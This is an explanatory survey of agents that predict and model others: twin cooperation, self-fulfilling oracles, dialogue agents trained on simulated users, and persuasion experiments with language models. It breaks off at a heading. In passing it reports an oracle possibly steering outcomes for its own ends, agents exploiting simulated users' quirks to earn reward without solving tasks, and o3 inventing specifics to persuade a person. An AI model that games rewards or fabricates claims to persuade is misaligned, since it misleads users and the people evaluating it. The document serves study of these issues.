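| c | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. For the values that Meulemans and colleagues use, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 3/4.

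An agent that treats its action as an intervention starts with some probability p that its twin cooperates, and uses the same p whether it cooperates or defects. It expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + p for any p.

The similarity between the twins can still affect p. For example, if c is 0.9 and the agent is 90% sure that it will cooperate, then p = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent expects 2.46 from cooperating and 4.28 from defecting, so it defects. If it then becomes certain that it will defect, p falls to 0.1, but it still expects more from defecting (1.4) than from cooperating (0.3). The value of c therefore never changes its decision. Two such twins get 1 each, while two identical twins that condition on their actions get 3 each.

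### Learning that the other player is a copy

An agent usually can't know at the start that it faces a twin. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated game in which two identical agents have to discover that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment can't explain any cooperation. Each assigns a prior probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being a separate random draw from the same range of policies.

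At first the agents may both defect, but each matching move supports the copy hypothesis. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of facing a copy is now

α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Given their payoffs, the agents cooperate once the probability of a copy exceeds 1/2. If α is 10% and m halves in each of the first four rounds, this probability rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%, so the agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth on.

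Whether they ever reach that point depends on the prior. If 20% of the prior weight is on policies that always defect, m can't fall below 0.2, and the probability of a copy never rises above 36%. The agents then defect forever, even though they are identical.

The agents are not easy to exploit in this set-up. A player who always defects can pass for a copy of the agent during the first four rounds. In the fifth round the agent cooperates and gets nothing, but the mismatch between their moves rules out the copy hypothesis, and the agent defects from then on.

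### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player's policy is the best response to the other players' actual policies. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives that both allow twins to cooperate.

A subjective embedded equilibrium consists of a policy and a set of beliefs for each agent. Each policy must be the best response to the agent's beliefs, where the agent evaluates untaken actions by conditioning. Those beliefs must give the correct probabilities for what actually happens. In the ε-version, the agent's probability for any event may be wrong by at most ε.

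In an embedded equilibrium, agents use a shared rule instead of private beliefs to reason about actions they don't take. The rule is a probability distribution over the universes that are possible given how the agents depend on one another, for example as copies. When an agent considers an action it never takes, it uses this distribution to predict what the others would do, and its policy must be the best response given those predictions. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the rule keeps everyone else's policy fixed.

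Their convergence theorem applies to games that repeat forever, in which every agent sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs. It assumes that each agent has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and always plays the best response by conditioning. Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, there is a time after which the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

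Meulemans and colleagues describe the agents' mutual predictions as infinite-order theory of mind. The agents end up with forecasts that remain correct when they are all forecasting one another. But the theorem is about probabilities of actions and observations. It doesn't require any agent to represent another's beliefs or desires.

Correct forecasts also do not determine the value of an action the agent never takes. Suppose two agents are certain that both will cooperate. The theory defines what would happen if one defected by starting with beliefs that give defection a small probability, then letting that probability shrink to zero. If the small probability is on both defecting, then the agent's defection implies the other's, and cooperation is best. If it is on the agent defecting alone, then the other would still cooperate, and the agent should defect for a payoff of 5. Both sets of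 beliefs converge to the same forecast. The shared rule in an embedded equilibrium resolves this ambiguity, but someone has to supply that rule.

The problem is worse if agents can't see everything or don't know how rewards work. An agent that believes any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster would never deviate, so nothing would correct the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this wider setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the agents have learned to behave well, unless they also explore enough to test their beliefs.

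An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate in the wider setting too, if it believes that its environment copies its moves. This belief is causally wrong, since the other player chooses separately, but it produces the same forecasts and behaviour.

### Do simple universes contain similar agents?

In the twin example, the agent must start with some belief that the other player is similar. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this belief comes from a preference for simple hypotheses. In the version of their framework that extends AIXI, a universe whose shortest description takes K bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The description of a universe with two identical agents has to specify the agent's program only once, so it is shorter than that of a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity. They prove that, with such weights, an agent's policy always carries some information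 about its environment.

Agents may also be similar for ordinary reasons. Several AI systems may run on the same base model, and agents that face the same task may arrive at similar solutions. An agent that takes this similarity into account can then predict how others will behave in situations it has never seen.

The proof establishes only that some link exists, and the link may be weak. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits and the instruction "the other player is a copy" takes 10. The universe with the copy is 2⁹⁹⁰ times as likely as the universe with one particular stranger whose program is also 1,000 bits long. But there are very many possible strangers, and their combined weight can be much larger than the copy's. If their weights add up to nearly 1, on a scale where the copy's weight is 2⁻¹⁰, the chance that the other player is a copy is only about one in a thousand.

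A preference for simplicity also gives a lot of weight to very short programs such as "always defect", the main rival explanation when two agents keep defecting together. The argument makes it reasonable to give similarity some weight, but it doesn't show that simplicity alone will get two copies to cooperate.

### Idealised agents and the disputed rule for choosing

No computer can exactly run the agents in these theorems, because the agents' hypotheses include universes that rely on an uncomputable oracle. Meulemans and colleagues still see a resemblance to language models and similar systems, which also predict actions and observations in a single stream. This is a reason to study such systems, but not evidence that they reach these equilibria.

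The twins' cooperation also depends on the evidential rule. Causal decision theorists reject this rule because the agent's choice can't change what the twin does, and the agent gets more by defecting whatever the twin does. On their view, cooperating only gives the agent good news about the twin. The usual reply is that twins who follow the evidential rule end up with more. The convergence theorem can't settle this dispute because its definition of a best response already assumes conditioning on the agent's own action. Meulemans and colleagues chose conditioning because it opens up new ways to cooperate and because it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

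The second reason also carries a risk. The model in the frog example predicted actions and observations together too, and it treated its own random pick as an informed one. A grain of truth doesn't protect an agent from such mistakes early on, but it does in the long run, because the agent eventually learns what its own actions are evidence of.

Including actions in the prediction can also go wrong if the agent's hypotheses don't include the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, an agent that predicts its whole history, including its own actions, using a mixture of roughly everything that programs can generate. But joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, so no program can generate its actions, and it has no grain of truth about itself.

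In one extremely simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then observes the same digit. Ordinary AIXI learns this pattern. For joint AIXI, some sequences of actions provably prevent the predictor from ever learning the pattern reliably, although a person would spot it at once.

The sequence in the proof is a worst case that joint AIXI might never produce, so Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that the agent fails in practice. They also show that rescaling its predictions to add up to one restores learning in every deterministic environment, but whether this works in environments with randomness is an open question. They say that a reflective oracle "neatly resolves" the problem, since the agent then belongs to its own class of hypotheses. The failure therefore doesn't apply directly to the agents of Meulemans and colleagues. It matters more for a real system, which has limited memory and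 probably can't include an exact model of itself among its hypotheses.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An agent that predicts itself may affect the outcome by acting on its prediction. A system that only answers questions can also affect the outcome, through the people who read its answers. AI safety researchers also call such a system an oracle, though it is an ordinary predictor, not the mathematical device described above.

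Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.9, the investors put in money, people work hard, and the chance of success is 0.9. If it announces 0.1, the investors leave and the chance is 0.1. An answer of 0.8 would also be correct, but only precariously. All three answers are self-consistent, meaning they are still correct after people have read them.

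Unlike the liar machine, which had no consistent answer without randomness, the founder's oracle has three. It can't choose among them on accuracy, so whichever it picks, it makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask for. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom for its own ends, for example by steering towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

Other researchers have suggested asking a counterfactual question, such as how likely success would be if nobody read the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 0.3. The founder and her investors read it, some of them lose confidence, and the chance drops to 0.2. The answer was correct only for a world in which nobody read it. Heitzig concludes that the counterfactual question is about the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe. The question can still be useful as a baseline,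 and it prevents the oracle from choosing between self-fulfilling answers.

Heitzig's own proposal is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if the reader adopted any part of it and acted on that part. Requiring only that the outcome fall within the set would be too weak, because the range from 0 to 1 always passes that test and is uninformative. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest set that meets the stricter requirement. The oracle must report that set, so it has no choice about what to report.

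For simple questions, Heitzig restricts the answer to an interval. Under a mild condition, one end is the probability if the oracle declines to answer, and the other is the probability the founder would reach by repeatedly asking, "And what if you told me that?" If the chance starts at 0.3 and each announcement lowers it further until it settles at 0.1, the answer is 0.1 to 0.3. This leaves out 0.9, which would also have come true if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent answer, but for this founder it would have to cover at least 0.1 to 0.9, giving her little guidance.

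The oracle must also estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. Heitzig has it treat the announcement as an intervention, which avoids the mistake from the frog example. But the oracle makes only one announcement, so its estimates for the others go untested, and an error in them could change which set it reports.

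## Dialogue agents that rehearse with simulated people

Heitzig's oracle has to estimate how people would react to announcements it never makes. A dialogue agent has the same problem, because it sees replies only to the remarks it sends. It can rehearse with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the human side of a conversation. Developers can use these rehearsals to train the agent's policy before it talks to real people. During a conversation, the agent can also simulate replies to several possible remarks and send the most promising remark.

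### Training on imagined conversations

In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) started from a weakness of the language models of the time. A good travel agent finds out what a customer likes before suggesting anything, but a model playing a travel agent tended to guess straight away. Its training had rewarded single responses, so it had little reason to ask a question that would pay off only several turns later. Reinforcement learning over whole conversations could correct this, but it needs conversations with many different people. Hong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write them:

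1. GPT-3.5 reads a description of the task and lists the kinds of people the agent might meet. For the travel agent, it came up with adventurers, indecisive travellers, people on a budget, luxury seekers and families.
2. The program picks a kind of person, an activity they like, and whether the agent succeeds. GPT-3.5 writes both sides of a conversation to match.
3. In a critique step, GPT-3.5 rewrites the conversation so that the customer doesn't reveal everything at once and the agent has to ask.
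4. A much smaller model, GPT-2, learns from these conversations by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of records and no new interaction.

The training estimates Q(s, a), the expected success if the agent makes remark a at point s in the conversation, and V(s), the value of the best remark available there. Only the end of a conversation earns a reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. But the estimate for each remark builds on the estimate for the next point, so a useful early question gets some of the credit. The agent then chooses with probability

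π(a | s) ∝ π_LM(a | s) × e^(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where π_LM is the probability that the underlying language model gives the remark, and β sets how much the estimated values matter. The method works one word fragment at a time, but whole remarks make it easier to follow. Suppose a blind recommendation succeeds 50% of the time, and asking about the customer's budget first raises this to 90%. If the underlying model would ask only 20% of the time and β is 4, the formula multiplies the odds of asking by about five, and the agent asks 55% of the time. An agent that only imitated the conversations would copy how often the question appears in them, however useful it was.

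The frog example suggests a risk here. GPT-3.5 had access to the customer's tastes when it wrote the travel agent's lines, so in a conversation meant to succeed, the agent might suggest a food tour before the customer has mentioned food. A model trained on the text alone could learn to guess. The critique step reduces this risk by having the agent find out what it needs to know during the conversation.

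Hong and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks, teaching a reinforcement learning concept to someone whose background it didn't know and recommending one of 18 holiday activities. Twelve people talked to both the trained agent and GPT-3.5 prompted to gather information first, then rated each from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Teaching, GPT-3.5 | Teaching, trained agent | Travel, GPT-3.5 | Travel, trained agent |
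|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural conversation | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5 asked its questions all at once. When a beginner asked about behaviour cloning, it replied with a numbered list of questions. The trained agent first asked whether the person had heard of artificial intelligence, then whether they had ever used a computer, and based its explanation on the answers.

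The researchers also staged difficult moments, such as a student who had overestimated their knowledge, and had the participants rate how different agents recovered. Agents that imitated the imagined conversations scored no more than 1.9 for overall satisfaction, while agents trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.7 and 3.4 on the two tasks. When the student was confused, an imitating agent rephrased its explanation, while the reinforcement-learning agent asked about the student's background. On the travel task, the reinforcement-learning agent's questions scored only 2.6, against 2.5 for the agent that imitated every conversation. Its higher satisfaction score on that task seems to have come more from changing its suggestions when the customer complained about the price. The researchers picked these moments because they expected imitating agents to do badly in them, so the gap is probably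 smaller in ordinary conversations.

Another test used 50 simulated customers. The trained agent's first suggestion was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, but by the end of the conversation the trained agent had succeeded 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. Hong and colleagues explain that the simulated customers described their tastes so readily that even poor questions eventually led to the right suggestion.

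### Simulating replies before speaking

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, use no training and search during the conversation instead. The search is over kinds of remark, such as asking a question or making a counter-offer. A language model turns each choice into a sentence and also writes the other person's reply. The search has two levels:

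1. Each kind of remark has a weight, and the agent picks kinds with higher weights more often.
2. The agent plays out a whole conversation, with the model writing both sides, until it reaches its goal or has used ten turns.
3. The program scores the result, giving 1 for success and subtracting 0.001 for each turn.
4. The program keeps the best sequence found so far and shifts the weights towards the remarks in it. A remark with probability P gains α(1 − P), where α is the step size, and each alternative loses α times its own probability.
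5. Level 1 repeats this up to ten times. Level 2 runs the whole of level 1 up to ten times and updates its own weights from the best sequence it has found.

In bargaining, the agent chooses among 11 kinds of remark. If they start with equal weights and α is 1, one update raises the chance of the favoured remark from 9% to 21%. The two-level search plays out up to 100 conversations but stops early if it finds no improvement.

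Wang and colleagues tested emotional support, tutoring in Italian translation, and bargaining over second-hand goods. The table gives the share of conversations that reached their goal and the average number of turns. For bargaining, it also gives the buyer's share of the gap between the two sides' target prices. DPDP is an earlier planner, and the table shows its results with tree search.

| Method | Emotional support | Tutoring | Bargaining | Buyer's share |
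|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 77%, 5.1 turns | 69%, 3.9 turns | 38%, 6.5 turns | 0.16 |
| DPDP | 99%, 2.1 turns | 97%, 2.5 turns | 97%, 2.8 turns | 0.27 |
| One level | 100%, 3.9 turns | 100%, 1.1 turns | 100%, 3.1 turns | 0.64 |
| Two levels | 100%, 3.7 turns | 100%, 1.0 turns | 100%, 2.6 turns | 0.52 |

With two levels, the buyer reached deals faster but on worse terms. This may be because the scoring rule rewards quick deals regardless of price.

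The perfect success rates are less impressive than they look because language models also played the other person in the tests, so the agent rehearsed with much the same partner it then met. In tutoring, the student was a model playing someone who had forgotten the Italian translation, and it "learned" the answer after about one turn. Human judges compared transcripts from the two versions of the search, but the users in those transcripts were also simulated.

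A small negotiation shows how simulated replies can decide an offer. Suppose a buyer wants a bicycle listed at $200 and hopes to pay $120. A deal scores the share of this $80 gap that the buyer wins, and no deal scores 0. The buyer is considering offers of $130 and $160, and simulates five replies to each:

- After the $130 offer, one seller accepts (0.875), two hold out for $160 and get it (0.5 each), and two end the conversation (0). The average is 0.375.
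- After the $160 offer, four sellers accept (0.5 each) and one gets $170 (0.375). The average is 0.475.

The $160 offer is better on average. But this search keeps the best single conversation, so under the same scoring it would favour $130, because one simulated seller happened to accept it. Keeping the best sequence makes sense in a puzzle, where the same moves always give the same result, but another seller may answer the same offer differently.

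### Do simulated customers behave like people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The tasks come from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings and retail orders for customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The simulated customers were more polite and talkative than the people. GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person returning an air purifier typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

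People were also more likely to object. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one person repeatedly told it "wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another request. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19% of turns, compared with 8% for people.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did. It was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

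They also scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success with it matched the human results. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

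Instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more realistically by revealing information gradually, expressing doubt and showing frustration made it less polite, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall score on a subset of tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Training the simulator seems more promising. In *MIMESIS* (2026), training on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour raised a simulator's fidelity score by 6.3 points. Still, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) calls the remaining gap between its simulator and real users significant.

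The human comparison is also limited because the participants were paid to play customers and had no bookings of their own at stake, and because the counts of polite or frustrated turns rely on lists of words and phrases.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user. On 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report a gain of nearly nine percentage points without changing the agent.

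They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users also predicted the agent's success less accurately for the second group. The agent's success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points across levels of task difficulty for speakers of Standard American English, and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the difference was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

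Part of each gap probably comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They measured difficulty in five simulated runs and compared those same success rates with the human results. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs 33% of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were bound to look easier when people tried them. But the sorting was the same for every group of speakers, so it doesn't readily explain why the gap was larger for some than for others.

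Correcting one trait can make a simulator better for some people and worse for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated users to be less polite, the gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indians, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

### How a simulator's errors reach the agent

An agent that chooses its remarks by simulation can choose badly when the simulated person differs from the real one. Suppose the bicycle buyer's simulated sellers are too agreeable, and the two who broke off negotiations after the $130 offer now settle at $160. The average for the $130 offer rises from 0.375 to 0.575, so the buyer chooses it over the $160 offer. If real sellers behave like the original five, two in five will break off negotiations.

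Training builds the same kind of error into the policy. Suppose again that the travel agent succeeds 90% of the time when it knows the customer's budget and 50% when it doesn't. If 80% of simulated customers mention their budget without being asked, an agent that never asks succeeds 82% of the time. Asking would add only eight points, so training that penalised long conversations could easily teach the agent to skip the question. But if only 10% of real customers mention their budget, the same agent succeeds 54% of the time with them, and asking would add 36 points.

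Agents trained with reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit a simulator's quirks. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes simulated users that agree with the agent's mistakes, which lets the agent earn approval without solving the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two agents, one trained with a predictable simulated user and the other with a more varied one. The first kept earning high rewards in training but got worse when another model, GPT-4.1, played the user. The second earned lower rewards in training but eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

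Training with more difficult simulated users doesn't necessarily help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares agents trained with strong users to agents trained with weak ones, who may not tell the agent everything it needs. On one benchmark, small models trained with weak users had a smaller drop in performance when weak users replaced strong ones, but only because they had done worse with strong users.

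Simulated users can understate an agent's ability as well as overstate it. In *UserRL* (2025), five doctoral students in computer science replaced the simulated users in two tests, and the models tended to do better with the students. *UserRL* attributes this to people treating the model as a collaborator, though computer scientists may be unusually helpful users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it performs with real people. This test is the most relevant to developers because an assistant can learn useful habits from a simulator that sounds unnatural.

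### Simulated users with explicit mental states

Simulated users usually improvise from a fixed description. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each one a written mental state that includes the user's values and constraints, current mood and concerns, unresolved goals, and trust in the assistant. Before each message, a language model updates this state, then writes the message to fit it.

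An assistant called the Oracle, unrelated to the oracles discussed earlier, can read this record when it replies. The researchers then train a smaller model, the student, to produce the Oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone. They also train it on questions and answers about the simulated users.

The simulated users stayed closer to their personal backgrounds in long conversations than simulated users without the record and the accompanying instructions on behaviour. All three student models that the researchers trained improved on every measure of personalisation. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of following a user's preferences rose from 23.4% to 56.8%. Two of the three models also improved on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and actions, but the third, OLMo-3-7B, lost seven to eight points on two of those tests.

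These are benchmark results, and no real users talked to the trained assistants. Human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of the training conversations, but they checked whether the conversations were coherent, not whether real people think that way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe the mental states as simulator settings rather than measurements of anyone's mind.

Learning from an assistant that knows what the user hasn't said also has a drawback. Suppose two customers send the same first message, but one is on a tight budget and the other isn't. The Oracle knows this, so it recommends a hostel to one and a hotel to the other. The student sees identical messages and learns to recommend each half the time. It would do better to ask about the budget, but the Oracle didn't need to ask, so the student may never see an example of that question. Hong and colleagues' critique step addresses this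 problem.

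## Persuasion as a test of modelling another mind

The assistant in *Mind2Dialogue* could read a record of what each simulated user believed and wanted. Speakers in an ordinary conversation have no such record, so to change someone's mind they have to find out what that person believes and wants, then predict how the person would react to different remarks.

Most tests of theory of mind in language models require less modelling of another mind than persuasion does. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and somebody moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it, and the right answer is the basket, because she doesn't know about the move. But a test-taker could get this right by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally.

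Planning with theory of mind means using a model of someone's beliefs and desires to choose what to say or do to them. A person who wants a friend to give up meat might first ask whether the friend cares more about animals or cooking time, then work out which argument would appeal to them. This involves comparing several possible remarks, most of which the speaker will never make. The speaker could compare them using general knowledge of people or by imagining being in the friend's place.

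### A round of MindGames

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test this ability. A persuader has eight messages to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal may affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

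The target is a bot that gives a proposal a point for each effect it likes, subtracts a point for each it dislikes, and chooses the proposal with the highest score. If the top proposals tie, it stays with the one it preferred earlier. It answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or likes, but volunteers nothing. It believes whatever the persuader discloses, and the game doesn't let the persuader state false effects.

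Suppose the persuader has to get the bot to choose proposal A. The bot likes public trust, dislikes fast development and doesn't care about safety.

| Proposal | Development speed | Public trust | Score at first | After two disclosures | If the bot knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls (bot doesn't know) | No effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Falls (bot doesn't know) | Rises (bot doesn't know) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
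| C | Rises (bot doesn't know) | Rises | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the bot prefers C because it knows that C would raise public trust. The persuader should tell the bot that A would slow development and that C would speed it up. Either fact alone produces a tie, so the bot stays with C, but the two together put A ahead. If the persuader also describes B's effects, B gets two points and the bot switches to B. The persuader then loses the game, because disclosures can't be taken back.

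The same message would backfire with a bot that liked fast development, because it would make C look even better. The persuader therefore has to ask what the bot likes and knows, and work out what it would choose after each possible disclosure.

Moore and colleagues estimated how often a persuader would win by luck. They counted two of the nine effects as necessary to disclose, two as fatal and five as harmless. A persuader who discloses six effects at random, with repeats allowed, avoids both fatal ones with probability (7/9)⁶ = 0.22. Given that, the probability of mentioning both necessary ones is

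1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶ = 0.34

The persuader therefore wins about 7.5% of the time, and no other number of random disclosures does better.

The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader can see what the bot knows and wants from the start, so a single message can win. In the hidden version, the persuader has to find out by asking.

### Asking before telling

The experimenters recruited 124 people, who played 202 hidden games and 199 revealed ones. Each model played about 200 of each. People won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of revealed games, but its success in hidden games was not reliably above 10%, the experimenters' generous estimate of chance. Its hidden score works out to 18% from one of their comparisons and 10% from another, both well below the human score. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about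 70% of revealed games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. None of these four models did much better than o1-preview in hidden games.

The models lost hidden games largely because they shared information before asking questions. People asked about everything the bot knew and wanted in about 40% of games, but no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 effects, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, but extra messages didn't help the models.

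Small changes to the hidden version greatly improved o1-preview's results. It won 60% of games after reading an example of a well-played round, and 80% when it had to choose questions and disclosures from a menu instead of writing freely. It could evidently use the answers once it had them. GPT-4o and the Llama models asked more questions under these changes but didn't win more often. Each of these tests had only 20 games.

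### From a bot to people

A follow-up study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 with three kinds of target. The first was the same bot, and the human persuaders' results against it come from the earlier study. In a second experiment, people played the target with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In a third, people kept their own views, which the experimenters estimated from a survey.

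| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

o3 showed the same pattern as o1-preview against the bot. With human targets, it did at least as well as the human persuaders, even in the hidden version.

The figures for human targets are less certain than those for the bot. The experimenters left out every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the target's values, which removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third. The 94% is 17 wins in 18 games. In the remaining games, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically reliable only in the revealed versions. When the experimenters put the excluded games back, o3 also had a reliable lead in hidden games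 with people who kept their own views.

### How a persuader can win without finding out

In one hidden game against the bot, o3 first told the bot that its proposal would speed up the development of language models and raise public trust in them. It didn't ask whether the bot liked these effects until its fourth message, when it learned that the bot disliked both. It then argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, and later that the proposal's effect on safety was far larger than its other effects, although effects in the game have no sizes. Neither argument changed the bot's choice.

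Arguments like these can work on people. In a conversation about ocean energy, one person asked how o3's proposal would help marine life. The game specifies only that it would. o3 made up the details in its reply, describing shielded turbines that spare fish, frames that act as artificial reefs, and a fund for kelp and coral that would receive 2% of revenue. The person eventually chose its proposal. Such an answer could appeal to almost anyone who asked the question, so o3 didn't need to know much about this person to give it.

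Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same disclosures as the human targets. In hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people and human persuaders persuaded 34%, but each would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Nearly all of their success with people therefore depended on something the bot doesn't respond to.

Even so, the human targets chose as well as the bot would have, or better. They made the same choice in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%. Some may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good, whereas the bot always stays with its earlier choice.

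People also volunteer information. A target who asks which option is best for the environment reveals a preference without being prompted. This helps explain how o3 won half of its hidden games with assigned values while asking an average of 0.4 questions per game, compared with 4.7 against the bot. But Moore and colleagues argue that volunteered information can't be the whole explanation. If persuaders had used it to choose better disclosures, those disclosures would have convinced the bot too.

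Their 2% figure is probably too low, because GPT-4o determines which disclosures the bot registers and sometimes misses them. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 in which a human rater found a disclosure. If GPT-4o detects each of two necessary disclosures about 76% of the time, the bot registers both only about 58% of the time. Correcting for this would still not bring the 2% close to 51%.

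### Beating expert persuaders

A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), confirms that language models can persuade people very well. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI system.

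One group of human persuaders was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something non-political, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

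These results show that the AI systems succeeded, but not how. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary whether persuaders were told a target's beliefs, so an AI system could have succeeded either by modelling each person or by giving everyone strong arguments.

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

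Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster, which requires no model of the listener. But a longer reply also leaves more room to answer a particular person's objections, so the result doesn't rule out tailoring. Even when its messages were short and slow, AI matched coached experts, so it must have had some skill in choosing what to say.

The MindGames data are less clear about the effect of length. With assigned values, o3 still outperformed human persuaders after a statistical adjustment for message length and the number of effects disclosed. However, o3's messages averaged about 250 characters and people's about 85, so there were probably too few messages of similar length for the adjustment to separate the effect of length from that of their other differences.

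### What losing to the bot shows

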